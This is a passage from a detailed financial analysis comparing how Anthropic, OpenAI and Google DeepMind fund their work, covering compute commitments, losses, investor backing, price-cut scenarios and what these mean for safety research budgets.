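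Of Anthropic's total commitment, $69.8 billion is due within 12 months of 30 September. Anthropic's cash after the public offering is more than three times that amount. But the total commitment is nearly four times its cash, so Anthropic can meet it only with a great deal of future revenue or new capital.

The largest deals differ in how easily Anthropic can leave them. The terms below are from Tom's Hardware, and a dash in the last column means no known stake in Anthropic.

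| Supplier | Amount | Runs to | Can Anthropic leave early? | Also a shareholder? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2bn in rent | Five-year leases | No, except on default | Yes |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5bn | 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 | – |
| Google | At least $114.5bn | 2033 | Only if Google breaches the contract | Yes |
| Amazon | At least $110bn | 2036 | Only if Amazon breaches the contract | Yes |
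| Microsoft | At least $44.9bn | 2033 | Only for a breach or undelivered capacity | Yes |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6bn | 2033 | Only in limited cases, such as late delivery | – |
| Lambda | About $41.3bn | 2034 | Partly, if Lambda fails to secure its site in time | – |
| AMD | Probably over $20bn, no fixed sum | Starts in 2027 | Only if AMD breaches the contract | Yes |

Most of Anthropic's obligations are hard to reduce. The main exception is the SpaceXAI contract, which Anthropic can cancel. At full delivery the contract costs about $3.1 billion a month, so ending it would save about $37 billion a year. But SpaceXAI can also cancel, and might do so when Anthropic needs the capacity.

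Some of Anthropic's suppliers are also investors. Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google about $3 billion by late 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions*. The share broker Augment puts Amazon's total commitment at up to $33 billion, some of which depends on milestones. Microsoft joined later. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025) reported that Microsoft and Nvidia would together invest more than $15 billion, and that Anthropic had promised to spend tens of billions on Microsoft's cloud.

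Over the life of these contracts, Anthropic will pay the suppliers far more than it receives from them. It will pay Amazon at least $110 billion, more than three times the maximum Amazon has agreed to invest. Amazon and Google also sell Claude through their cloud platforms and keep a fee on those sales. According to 24 Chasa, these platforms brought in 47 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025.

If a price war threatened Anthropic, these companies would have good reasons to put in more money. At the offering price, Amazon and Google each held a stake worth over $100 billion, and they would also lose a huge customer if Anthropic failed. But Google has a reason to hesitate, since it sells competing models. A rescue by a supplier would also probably fund data centres more than safety, because the supplier could insist that Anthropic spend the money on the supplier's servers.

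### A 20 percent price cut

If Anthropic's prices had been 20 percent lower throughout the first half of 2026 and customers had used just as much, its revenue would have been $3.26 billion lower. The fees it pays cloud resellers would presumably have fallen too. Those fees and marketing together were about 19 percent of revenue. If both had fallen in proportion to revenue, Anthropic would have saved about $0.6 billion, but the actual saving would have been smaller because marketing costs don't automatically fall with prices.

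| First half of 2026 | Actual | 20% lower prices, no savings | 20% lower prices, largest saving on fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.29bn | $13.03bn | $13.03bn |
| Operating costs | $16.98bn | $16.98bn | $16.36bn |
| Operating loss | $0.69bn | $3.95bn | $3.33bn |
| Coverage ratio | 96% | 77% | 80% |

The lost revenue would have made Anthropic's operating loss about five times as large, but it equals only 2.5 percent of the cash the company held at the end of June. Operating cash flow would have fallen from $3.9 billion to about $0.6 billion. Anthropic could have gotten through those six months without cutting anything, including safety research.

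The same cut costs more later because the company has grown. At the third quarter's pace, 20 percent of revenue is $13.6 billion a year, or about a fifth of the commitments due within 12 months. If revenue also stopped growing, Anthropic would take in $54 billion a year. It would owe $70 billion for computing and about $30 billion for other costs, at the third quarter's rate, so it would lose around $46 billion a year. Its $237 billion would last about five years at that rate, and less in practice, because the payments rise as suppliers deliver more capacity.

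The price cut accounts for less than a third of that $46 billion. The other $32 billion comes from assuming that growth stops while computing costs keep rising. A single round of price cuts is therefore a much smaller threat to Anthropic's safety budget than a long stall in demand. The two could easily happen together, since labs are most likely to cut prices hard when they have capacity they can't sell.

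For now, assuming that use will stay constant is pessimistic. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* reports that some corporate customers have begun using less AI as their bills rise. Lower prices might bring some of that use back.

### Safety spending in the filing

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the November amendment added text on AI safety, but that text does not seem to have come with a budget. *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (Hindustan Times, 2026) describes one of the few sums for a public purpose, a $200 million commitment to study AI's effects on the economy and society with governments. That sum is about one day of the company's operating costs in the third quarter.

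The filing has more detail on revenue that safety measures put at risk. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. It keeps charging these customers while it investigates them, so catching them sooner would reduce its revenue. Some of the violations are commercial and have little to do with safety, but a company short of money would still have a reason to investigate slowly.

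Safety work can also cause delays that never appear as safety spending. Anthropic postponed the initial training of a new model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft. It told investors that it needs increasingly capable models to attract customers, and that stronger safeguards can delay those models.

In a reply to the AI-safety advocate Nathan Calvin, which thezvi reprints, Amodei argued that Anthropic's decisions show how much it will give up. He pointed out that the company had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but held them back from general release until June, when it had better safeguards against their use in hacking. He also cited its refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control and biology filters so strict that competitors use them as a selling point against Claude. Calvin's own list of decisions included Anthropic's $500 billion of computing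 deals and its dropping of earlier commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that its models were safe enough. Amodei defended that change as necessary for flexibility. thezvi accepts that the choices Amodei cited were costly but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

These examples are better evidence of Anthropic's priorities than a research budget would be, because in them the company gave up sales. They also come from a year of extraordinary growth. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told NPR that the founders and the trust agreed to delay Mythos when they felt they were ahead of their rivals.

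Safety work has a strong competitor for research money in the effort to automate AI development. thezvi reads the prospectus as a plan for "closing the loop", in which AI does more and more of the work of building better AI. He says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. If managers believe that, they will find it very hard to cut this effort's funding in a bad year and would have to make cuts elsewhere.

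### Who could protect the budget

The founders' voting control and the trust that elects most of the board are meant to let Anthropic put safety ahead of profit, but neither guarantees a level of safety spending. As a benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance profit against its public purpose, but this duty sets no minimum for either. Directors who halved the safety budget to keep the company solvent could plausibly argue that they had met it.

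Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can replace directors. Its five trustees choose four of the seven board members, and the founders effectively choose the rest. A board with a majority from the trust could block a safety budget cut that management wanted. But the trust has no vote on most other matters, and thezvi considers it a good body for corporate governance rather than for AI safety.

The founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes, so they can outvote outside shareholders as long as enough founders stay. If fewer than three remain for 90 days, a 450-day transition begins, after which their special share disappears, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The Los Angeles Times describes a longer delay of about three years. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares, so their influence comes from contracts and future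 funding.

Legal scholars doubt that voting rules are enough. Roberto Tallarita, who suggested that founders and employees might ally against the trust, also expects the share price to fall when a safety decision hurts profits. That would give investors a reason to press for a change. The founders can outvote them, but employees with much of their wealth in shares may agree with the investors. According to the Los Angeles Times, it is unclear what would happen if the trustees decided that the founders were no longer devoted to safety. The newspaper notes that Google, whose early motto was "Don't be evil", faced federal charges over users' privacy within a decade of going public.

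Anthropic has also set aside money for the public in a form that is harder to take back. The filing assigns 5 percent of its shares to an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). At the offering price, that stake is worth $55 billion, or $75 billion counting all the shares Anthropic may yet have to issue. The fund is separate from the company's safety budget, but it is the clearest case of spending on the public good that depends on investors rather than customers. If the share price fell by half, the fund would lose half its value, even if Anthropic's revenue grew that year.

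## OpenAI's accounts

OpenAI has not yet had to publish its accounts. According to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads*, it filed a prospectus confidentially in June 2026. It had not made one public by early December and now expects to list in 2027. Most of what outsiders know about its finances comes from leaks.

The most reliable leaked figures cover 2024 and 2025. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, used audited accounts and says the Financial Times verified them independently. The 2026 figures come from documents and presentations that OpenAI gave investors, as reported by The Information, The Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times. Outsiders can't check these figures until OpenAI publishes a prospectus, and newspapers have already reported two different losses for the same quarter.

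### Customers' share of the costs

In 2025 OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion. It spent $19.18 billion on research and development, $7.5 billion on cost of revenue (mainly the computing that serves customers), $5.73 billion on sales and marketing and $1.57 billion on administration. Revenue covered 38 percent of these costs, leaving an operating loss of $20.92 billion.

The table's first-quarter figures for 2026 come from The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*, which cites The Information. Second-quarter revenue comes from Business Standard's *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026), and adjusted losses for the second and third quarters come from Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. The adjusted losses exclude stock-based pay, which was $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according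 to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. Adding it back gives the $13.5 billion loss quoted from the Financial Times in Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026).

| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Coverage ratio | Loss without stock-based pay | Coverage ratio without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
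| 2024 | $3.70bn | $8.78bn | 30% | – | – |
| 2025 | $13.07bn | $20.92bn | 38% | – | – |
| First quarter 2026 | $5.7bn | $9.3bn | 38% | $7.0bn | 45% |
| Second quarter 2026 | $6.7bn | – | – | $10.1bn | 40% |
| Third quarter 2026 | $10.0bn | $13.5bn | 43% | $10.9bn | 48% |

OpenAI's revenue did not cover its costs outside research in 2024 or 2025. It fell short of the cost of serving, selling and administration by about $1 billion in 2024 and $1.7 billion in 2025. Anthropic, by contrast, had about two thirds of its revenue left after serving and selling costs in the first half of 2026. Without investors, OpenAI could not have had a research department of any size in 2024 or 2025, so it could hardly have had safety teams.

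The coverage ratio improved a little during 2026, but investors had to fill a larger gap. Between the first and third quarters, revenue rose by $4.3 billion and costs rose by $8.5 billion. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was larger than Anthropic's combined operating losses since its founding.

Part of the difference between the two labs comes from how they count revenue. Anthropic includes the cut that cloud platforms take, but OpenAI counts only its own 20 percent share of sales on Microsoft's cloud, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*. This affects revenue more than it affects the coverage ratio. If OpenAI had booked another $1 billion of such sales in the third quarter, with $1 billion of matching costs, its ratio would have been 45 percent instead of 43.

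### Losses and cash

OpenAI's net loss for 2025 was $60.35 billion, of which $41.55 billion came from revaluing convertible interests and warrants (rights to buy shares) in the year it restructured. As at Anthropic, that charge used no cash. The more widely quoted loss of $38.5 billion excludes the share of the total that OpenAI assigned to other owners of its subsidiaries. Jacobs, in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, subtracts the restructuring charge from that smaller figure to get an underlying loss of about $8 billion. This far understates the loss from the business, which was $20.92 billion from operations alone.

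OpenAI burned about $8 billion in cash in 2025. In the first quarter of 2026 it burned $3.7 billion, while its operating loss was $9.3 billion. Stock-based pay accounted for $2.3 billion of the $5.6 billion difference. The rest probably came from a mixture of depreciation, customers' prepayments and bills that OpenAI had not yet paid. At the end of 2025 it owed Microsoft $3.64 billion, about two and a half months of its spending with Microsoft.

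OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, which leaves about $41 billion for the last three quarters, or nearly $14 billion a quarter. Unlike in the first quarter, that is more than its adjusted losses of $10 billion to $11 billion. The extra cash must be going to things that do not yet count as operating costs, such as equipment or deposits on future computing, or to old bills.

OpenAI's stock-based pay comes to more than $10 billion a year at the third quarter's rate. If a fall in the share price forced the company to replace half of it with cash, its annual cash burn would rise by about $5 billion.

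### Free users and the gross margin

OpenAI's adjusted gross margin fell from 40 percent in 2024 to 33 percent in 2025, then recovered to 39 percent in the first quarter of 2026. But the margin calculated from the audited accounts, by subtracting cost of revenue from revenue, rose from 28 percent in 2024 to 43 percent in 2025. OpenAI's adjusted figure must count costs differently, and nobody outside the company can tell exactly how.

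Free users make any such figure hard to interpret, because the margin depends on whether the company includes them in its serving costs. By the third quarter of 2026, about 100 million people paid for ChatGPT, or 8.5 percent of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). At that rate, 17 of every 200 users pay. If each pays $20 a month and costs $5 to serve, together they bring in $340 and cost $85, a margin of 75 percent. If each free user costs 50 cents a month, the other 183 cost $91.50, and including them lowers the margin to 48 percent.

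A company could instead treat free use as advertising and book its cost under sales and marketing, which grew fivefold at OpenAI in 2025. It is unclear whether OpenAI does this. Microsoft supplied most of the computing for OpenAI's products at the time, but only $527 million of that year's sales and marketing costs went to Microsoft. That amount would probably have been larger if free use had made up much of those costs.

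Advertising has begun to cover some of the cost of OpenAI's free use. The company's advertising business reached $3 billion in annualised revenue in late 2026, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. That is less than $3 a year for each free user. Free use costs Anthropic much less, and a fall in API prices doesn't reduce this cost. OpenAI could save money by limiting free use before cutting research, but it told staff in December that it has no plans to drop the free tier.

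### A run rate of $50 billion or $70 billion

In the autumn of 2026, investors first heard that OpenAI's annualised revenue for September was approaching $70 billion, then heard in October that it was almost $50 billion. Actual third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, or $40 billion annualised.

An annualised figure, or run rate, is a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12, or four recent weeks' revenue multiplied by 13. When sales grow quickly, the last month of a quarter brings in more than the average month, so the run rate is higher than four times the quarter's revenue. A run rate of $50 billion means about $4.2 billion in September. That leaves $5.8 billion of the quarter's $10 billion for July and August, or $2.9 billion a month, compared with an average of $2.2 billion in the second quarter. These figures are plausible, especially since OpenAI released GPT-6 in September and sales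 jumped.

The $70 billion figure can't be on the same basis. It would mean sales of $5.8 billion in September and only $2.1 billion a month in July and August, so sales would have had to fall over the summer before nearly tripling. In the Business Standard article, Reuters' source said the discrepancy arose mainly from an attempt to make OpenAI's figures comparable with Anthropic's, which include sales through cloud partners. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* instead attributes it to investors, who took an estimate of $40 billion for August and added the 70 percent growth that OpenAI had reported, which gives $68 billion. Both explanations may be partly true.

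The run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20 percent below OpenAI's internal target for the quarter. If it stays there through December, revenue will be about $12.5 billion for the fourth quarter and about $35 billion for the year, the annual figure OpenAI has told investors to expect. OpenAI forecasts $105 billion for 2027, which would require average monthly revenue about twice as large as November's.

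### The money from investors

In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it had raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Amazon promised $50 billion, and Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank promised $30 billion each, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round*. The total includes $35 billion that Amazon will hold back until OpenAI either lists its shares or achieves AGI. This is the only part of the round that the contract ties to AGI by name, and it can't pay for the years of research leading up to AGI unless OpenAI lists first.

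At the end of March OpenAI held more than $73 billion in cash and securities, up from roughly $40 billion three months earlier. The Decoder concluded that OpenAI needed no new capital for now, but warned that a price war with Anthropic and Chinese labs could change that. By September OpenAI was looking for more money.

OpenAI's plans had become much more expensive. The table shows how its cash burn forecasts changed. The first three rows come from The Decoder, and the last from Dina, who cites The Information.

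| Date of forecast | Burn in 2026 | Burn in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter 2025 | about $8bn | about $20bn |
| Third quarter 2025 | $17bn | $35bn |
| First quarter 2026 | $25bn | $57bn |
| December 2026 | $45bn | $40bn |

The main cause of the extra $20 billion in 2026 must be that OpenAI chose to spend more or to spend sooner, because its revenue forecast has risen. In February it forecast revenue of $30 billion for the year, and it now expects $35 billion despite its price cuts. Low prices may have contributed indirectly by attracting use that is expensive to serve. The total for 2026 and 2027 is $85 billion in the latest forecast and $82 billion in February's, so much of the overrun may be a matter of timing. The latest forecast for 2027 assumes that revenue triples.

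OpenAI's remaining cash is uncertain. The company said it ended the third quarter with more than $130 billion "on its balance sheet", but that may include loans, other assets or money investors have promised. Starting from $73 billion, adding the roughly $50 billion of unconditional money still to come from the March round and subtracting two quarters of burn gives about $95 billion. At the 2026 rate of burn, $95 billion would last about two years and $130 billion nearly three.

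### The $20 billion round

OpenAI set out in September 2026 to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. It later lowered the target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. It had received about $11 billion by mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*, while CNBC's sources put the figure at $15 billion. In early December the round was still open and OpenAI had given investors more time.

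Investors complained to the Financial Times about the size of OpenAI's losses, the vagueness of its annualised figures and its non-binding spending commitments, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*. One investor who owned shares in both labs said of their valuations, "They do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another."

These complaints count against the investor claim. An investor willing to wait for AGI would hardly care whether September's run rate was $50 billion or $70 billion. There may be many such investors, but by late 2026 there were too few to fill a $30 billion round on OpenAI's terms, and the others wanted better accounts. So OpenAI's access to capital depends to some extent on its revenue, which is consistent with the revenue claim.

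But the round is far from showing that investor capital has run out. The reduced valuation is still 47 percent above March's and about 36 times expected 2026 revenue, a price investors would pay only if they expected enormous growth. Selling $20 billion of shares at a $1.25 trillion valuation dilutes existing owners by 1.6 percent. The $10 billion cut from the round would have covered less than three months of OpenAI's cash burn.

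*OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) points to a broad fall in AI shares, caused by anxiety about the industry's spending and the prospect of stricter regulation after the American midterm elections. Falling model prices do not seem to have been the main worry. Anthropic was also selling a record amount of stock in the same weeks. An investor with complete faith in AGI could reasonably have bought Anthropic's shares instead of OpenAI's, because Anthropic seemed more likely to build it or to lose less money on the way.

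OpenAI's other sources of money are limited for now. It has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. It has also postponed its listing to 2027, a delay that its chief executive, Sam Altman, attributed in September to safety concerns. If that was the real reason, OpenAI delayed raising a large amount of capital for the sake of safety, but the weak market also gave it a commercial reason to wait.

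### Microsoft's two roles

Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI by late 2025, according to Verdict's *OpenAI closes $122bn funding round at $852bn valuation*. In 2025 alone, OpenAI's expenses to Microsoft were $17.2 billion, more than Microsoft had invested in it since 2019. These expenses included $10.59 billion of research and development, which Zitron takes to be mostly the cost of training models, and $6.05 billion of cost of revenue.

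Microsoft owned 27 percent of OpenAI after the October 2025 restructuring, so it shares in OpenAI's losses. Futurism's *The Amount of Money OpenAI Lost Last Quarter Will Make You Choke* reported that these losses reduced Microsoft's profit by $3.1 billion in one quarter that autumn. Microsoft has good reasons to help OpenAI in a crisis, as Amazon and Google do with Anthropic, and it could do so simply by letting OpenAI pay later.

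Besides renting servers to OpenAI, Microsoft collects 20 percent of OpenAI's revenue, according to The Decoder. That would be about $2.6 billion for 2025. If lower prices reduce OpenAI's revenue, Microsoft bears part of the loss, because OpenAI owes it 20 cents less for each dollar of lost sales.

Some of OpenAI's investors are also its customers. In 2025, SoftBank paid OpenAI $867 million and Microsoft paid $303 million. If OpenAI counted all of this as revenue, about 9 percent of its revenue that year came from these two shareholders. In a downturn, they might well keep buying to support their investment, or they might have less to spend just when OpenAI's shares fell.

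### Computing plans

The published totals for OpenAI's computing plans measure different things. The company once said it would spend more than $1.4 trillion, the largest of these totals, on physical infrastructure over an unspecified number of years. In February 2026 it told investors it would spend $665 billion on training and running models through 2030, nearly $440 billion of it on training. By December it had signed up for around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, according to the Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times. One contract with the cloud company Oracle accounts for $300 billion over five years.

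If the $750 billion were spread evenly over the four years from 2027, OpenAI would pay almost $190 billion a year. Its forecasts for 2027, of $105 billion in revenue and $40 billion in cash burn, allow for total spending of only about $145 billion, including wages. Either the payments grow towards the end of the decade or OpenAI expects to get out of some of them. Investors' doubts about non-binding commitments suggest that it may be freer to do so than Anthropic, but nobody can compare the contracts without a prospectus.

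A slowdown at OpenAI also hurts the companies it would ask for help. When The Wall Street Journal reported the missed revenue target in December, shares in chipmakers and cloud companies fell sharply, according to Mint. Nvidia and Oracle both rely on OpenAI as a major customer, and Nvidia is one of its largest investors.

### A price cut at OpenAI

If OpenAI's prices had been 20 percent lower in the third quarter of 2026 and usage had been the same, its revenue would have been $8 billion instead of $10 billion. It would have paid Microsoft $0.4 billion less and lost $15.1 billion instead of $13.5 billion, and its coverage ratio would have been 35 percent. Over a year, the price cut would cost OpenAI about $6.4 billion, or a seventh of the cash burn expected for 2026. These figures overstate the effect of cutting API prices alone, because many customers pay a fixed subscription.

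OpenAI's loss grows by only 12 percent, whereas Anthropic's became about five times as large in the same test. OpenAI resembles lab B in the earlier example, which lost less than lab A but had to raise the missing money sooner.

A failure to grow would be much worse. Suppose OpenAI's revenue in 2027 stays at its present run rate of $50 billion instead of reaching the planned $105 billion. If the shortfall comes from customers using less than planned, serving costs fall too. At a gross margin of 39 percent, OpenAI would lose about $21 billion of gross profit and burn $61 billion instead of $40 billion. If customers use as much as planned but at half the price, serving costs don't fall, and OpenAI would burn about $95 billion, before any saving on Microsoft's share. By the lower estimate above, that would use up its entire reserve in a year.

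In practice OpenAI would change its plans long before then. In February it expected to spend around $65 billion on training models in 2027, so it could save far more by delaying a training run than by closing every safety team. Its managers might not choose to delay one, but they have already dropped products, such as the video generator Sora, to save computing power.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told employees in a December 2026 memo that "our most important business metric will be top-line revenue", and that it "helps pay for the research and compute" behind cheaper and more widely available AI. He added that the more efficiently OpenAI computes, the more capacity it can use to earn revenue. He also promised to keep prioritising safeguards and urged staff to resist commercial pressures that get in the way of the mission. The parts of the memo quoted in the press set a measurable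 target for revenue but none for safety. That makes it easier for an OpenAI manager to defend a project that sells than one that only reduces risk.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, promised in March 2026 to make $1 billion in grants over the following year, according to *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*, an Associated Press report published by WTOP. It had already pledged $25 billion in October 2025, without giving a deadline. Both sums far exceed the $7.6 million it gave away in 2024.

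Nearly all of the foundation's wealth is a stake in OpenAI, which the company valued at $130 billion in October 2025. OpenAI was then worth about $500 billion, so the stake was roughly a quarter of the company. New investors have bought shares since, so at a valuation of $1.25 trillion the stake would be worth around $270 billion. If that valuation fell by a tenth, the foundation would lose about $27 billion on paper, more than it has pledged in total. The $1 billion of grants is less exposed to such a fall because it is a small part of the stake, but the foundation still needs a way to turn shares into cash.

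The grants will support health research and work on AI's effects on jobs, the economy and mental health. A programme on "AI resilience" under Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, will address new problems created by more capable AI. Some of this may well count as safety work. But the money is separate from the budget of OpenAI's own safety teams, and a grant to an outside group cannot replace researchers who have access to the company's unreleased models.

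The foundation has more influence over those teams through its control of the company than through its grants. Its board could in principle insist that OpenAI protect safety research in a bad year, though doing so might lower the value of the foundation's own endowment.

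## Google DeepMind and Alphabet's money

Alphabet's profits, mainly from advertising, pay for most of Google DeepMind's research, so the lab fits neither the revenue claim nor the investor claim well. Customers pay for its Gemini models, but Google's cloud and consumer businesses collect the money. Investors can buy shares in Alphabet but not in the lab itself.

### Where the lab's costs appear

Alphabet reports operating profit for three groups of businesses. Google Services includes search, YouTube and consumer subscriptions. Google Cloud rents out computing and sells business software and access to Gemini. Other Bets includes the robotaxi company Waymo. Alphabet reports costs that it does not assign to any of these businesses separately, as "Alphabet-level activities". According to Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its report for the quarter to June, these costs are mainly for shared AI research,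 including the staff and computing needed to develop its general AI models. Google DeepMind develops those models, so most of its costs are presumably in this category.

The table's first-half figures come from that filing, and the third-quarter figures come from Exame's *Dona do Google amplia queima de caixa* (2026) and TechCentral.ie's *Shares in Google owner Alphabet plummet on profit miss, ad slowdown*. Third-quarter profit for Google Services is its revenue multiplied by its reported margin, and the Alphabet-level figure is the remainder.

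| 2026 | Revenue, first half | Operating result, first half | Revenue, third quarter | Operating result, third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Services | $184.2bn | +$80.1bn | $96.3bn | +$39.2bn |
| Google Cloud | $44.8bn | +$15.4bn | $30.7bn | +$11.1bn |
| Other Bets | $0.8bn | −$3.9bn | $0.4bn | −$2.0bn |
| Alphabet-level activities | – | −$11.2bn | – | about −$7.7bn |
| **Whole group** | $229.7bn | +$80.5bn | $127.6bn | +$40.6bn |

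Alphabet-level costs were 75 percent higher in the first half than a year earlier, and at the third quarter's rate they would come to about $31 billion a year. Google Services alone earned five times the third quarter's Alphabet-level costs in that quarter. Alphabet's coverage ratio was 147 percent, compared with 97 percent at Anthropic and 43 percent at OpenAI.

The Alphabet-level line is only a rough guide to what Google DeepMind costs. It includes unrelated philanthropy, certain fines, and some legal and finance costs. But it leaves out the cost of running Gemini for customers, because Alphabet charges its businesses for the computing they use. OpenAI's $23.5 billion of costs in the same quarter include serving customers, so the two figures are not comparable.

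### DeepMind's British accounts

The lab's British company, DeepMind Technologies Limited, files its own accounts. It reported revenue of £826 million for 2020, up from £266 million in 2019, and a profit of £44 million after a loss of £477 million. These figures are weak evidence of demand for its work, because its income came from other Alphabet companies, which paid it for research. Alphabet controls both DeepMind and the companies that pay it, so it can turn a DeepMind loss into a profit by raising the price they pay.

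The British accounts also cover only part of the present lab. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, a research team based mainly in California, and the accounts leave out staff employed by other Alphabet companies. They also omit what Google spends on designing and building its own AI chips, called TPUs. For a safety experiment run from London, the British accounts might therefore include the researcher's salary, while most of the cost of the chips appears elsewhere in the group.

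### Who decides the budget

According to Alphabet, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, uses each business's operating profit to decide how to divide money among them in an annual plan, then compares results with the plan. That method doesn't work for shared AI research, which has costs but no revenue of its own, so he has to judge the research by what it contributes to Search and Cloud, or by what he expects from it later.

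Alphabet funds Google DeepMind internally, so Pichai can question the researchers and see unfinished work, which an outside investor usually can't do. But he can also cut a successful lab's budget because another part of the group is in trouble, as oil companies cut investment in their non-oil subsidiaries when oil prices collapsed in 1986.

In 2026 the lab's main rivals for computing inside Alphabet were probably Cloud's customers. By the end of September they had ordered $561 billion of services that Google had yet to deliver, according to La Gazette France's *La publicité ralentit chez Google*, and Google had begun renting capacity from other companies to meet demand. Cloud's operating margin was 36 percent, which implies that computing that costs Alphabet $100 million sells for about $157 million. If a safety team uses that computing instead, Alphabet also forgoes about $57 million in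 profit. This is only an illustration, because Cloud's margin also reflects office software and other products.

If a price war made computing less profitable to sell, Alphabet would give up less profit by using its chips for research. Google DeepMind's researchers would then have a somewhat easier time getting chips, provided that Alphabet still had the money to run them.

Pichai told analysts in October that Alphabet's investment was "a long-range planning process, not a short-term allocation exercise", according to TechCentral.ie. That makes Alphabet less likely to cut total computing after one bad quarter. It doesn't protect the portion that goes to safety, which managers can change without cancelling any data centres.

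The lab also competes for staff, and Alphabet pays its employees partly in its own shares. The shares fell more than 10 percent in after-hours trading after the October results showed slower advertising growth than analysts had expected. A safety researcher's pay at Google DeepMind therefore depends more on advertising than on the price of Gemini.

### The talks about independence

Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and DeepMind's leaders later spent years negotiating for more independence. They considered a legal structure used by nonprofits, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that the talks had ended without a deal.

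As a result, Google DeepMind has no equivalent of Anthropic's trust or the OpenAI Foundation, and Alphabet's management has the final say over its safety budget. Even an independent DeepMind would have needed either a long-term funding commitment from Google or its own investors, because its income came from Alphabet companies.

### Bonds and shares for data centres

Advertising profits no longer cover everything Alphabet wants to build. The company spent $80.6 billion on capital investment in the first half of 2026 and $51.4 billion in the third quarter, mostly on data centres and chips. It expects to spend $195 billion to $205 billion over the whole year. Its finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, expects spending to rise significantly in 2027, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter*.

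In 2025 Alphabet's businesses brought in $73 billion more cash than the company spent running and expanding them. In the third quarter of 2026 they brought in $9.1 billion less than it spent, the second shortfall in a row. A $5.2 billion payment for a European antitrust fine accounted for more than half of that gap, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss*.

Alphabet therefore turned to investors. It sold about $52 billion of bonds in the first half of the year and another $28.7 billion in the third quarter. In June it raised $49.6 billion from ordinary shares and preferred shares that will convert into ordinary ones, including $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway. It raised another $12.4 billion from new shares in the third quarter. TechCentral.ie links the third-quarter share sale to Alphabet's AI plans, but Alphabet had said it would use the money from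 that share programme mainly to pay taxes on employees' share awards.

Existing shareholders have also contributed indirectly, because Alphabet spent $28.3 billion on buying back its shares in the first half of 2025 and nothing in the first half of 2026. It could have reduced its need for outside money further by investing less, so this borrowing reflects a choice to grow quickly more than financial distress.

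Alphabet shows little sign of a financing constraint. In 2026 it found buyers for 100-year sterling bonds. It also held $265.1 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of September. That figure overstates what it can spend at once, because June's total of $242.5 billion included $80 billion of SpaceX shares that it could not yet freely sell.

At the end of June, Alphabet had $811 billion in purchase commitments and other contractual obligations, of which $200.7 billion was due within a year. The total equals about 19 months of Alphabet's revenue at the third quarter's rate, whereas Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments equals about 13 years of its revenue.

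### What cheaper Gemini models would cost

Alphabet publishes usage figures for the Gemini API but not its revenue. Alphabet's models processed nearly 32 billion tokens a minute through their APIs in late 2026, according to IBTimes UK. That is about 16,800 trillion tokens a year, which would bring in $16.8 billion for every dollar charged, on average, per million tokens.

The average price must be far below the list price of the best models. At Gemini 4 Carbon's December price, with three input tokens for each output token, the average would be $8 and yearly revenue would be about $135 billion, more than Google Cloud earns from all its products. Customers probably use cheaper models much of the time, or send the same text repeatedly at a discount.

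The table shows what a 20 percent price cut would cost at three possible average prices, if use and serving costs stayed the same. The last column compares the loss with Alphabet's annualized third-quarter operating profit of $162 billion.

| Average price per million tokens | Yearly API revenue | Profit lost after a 20% cut | Share of group operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.25 | $4.2bn | $0.8bn | 0.5% |
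| $1 | $16.8bn | $3.4bn | 2% |
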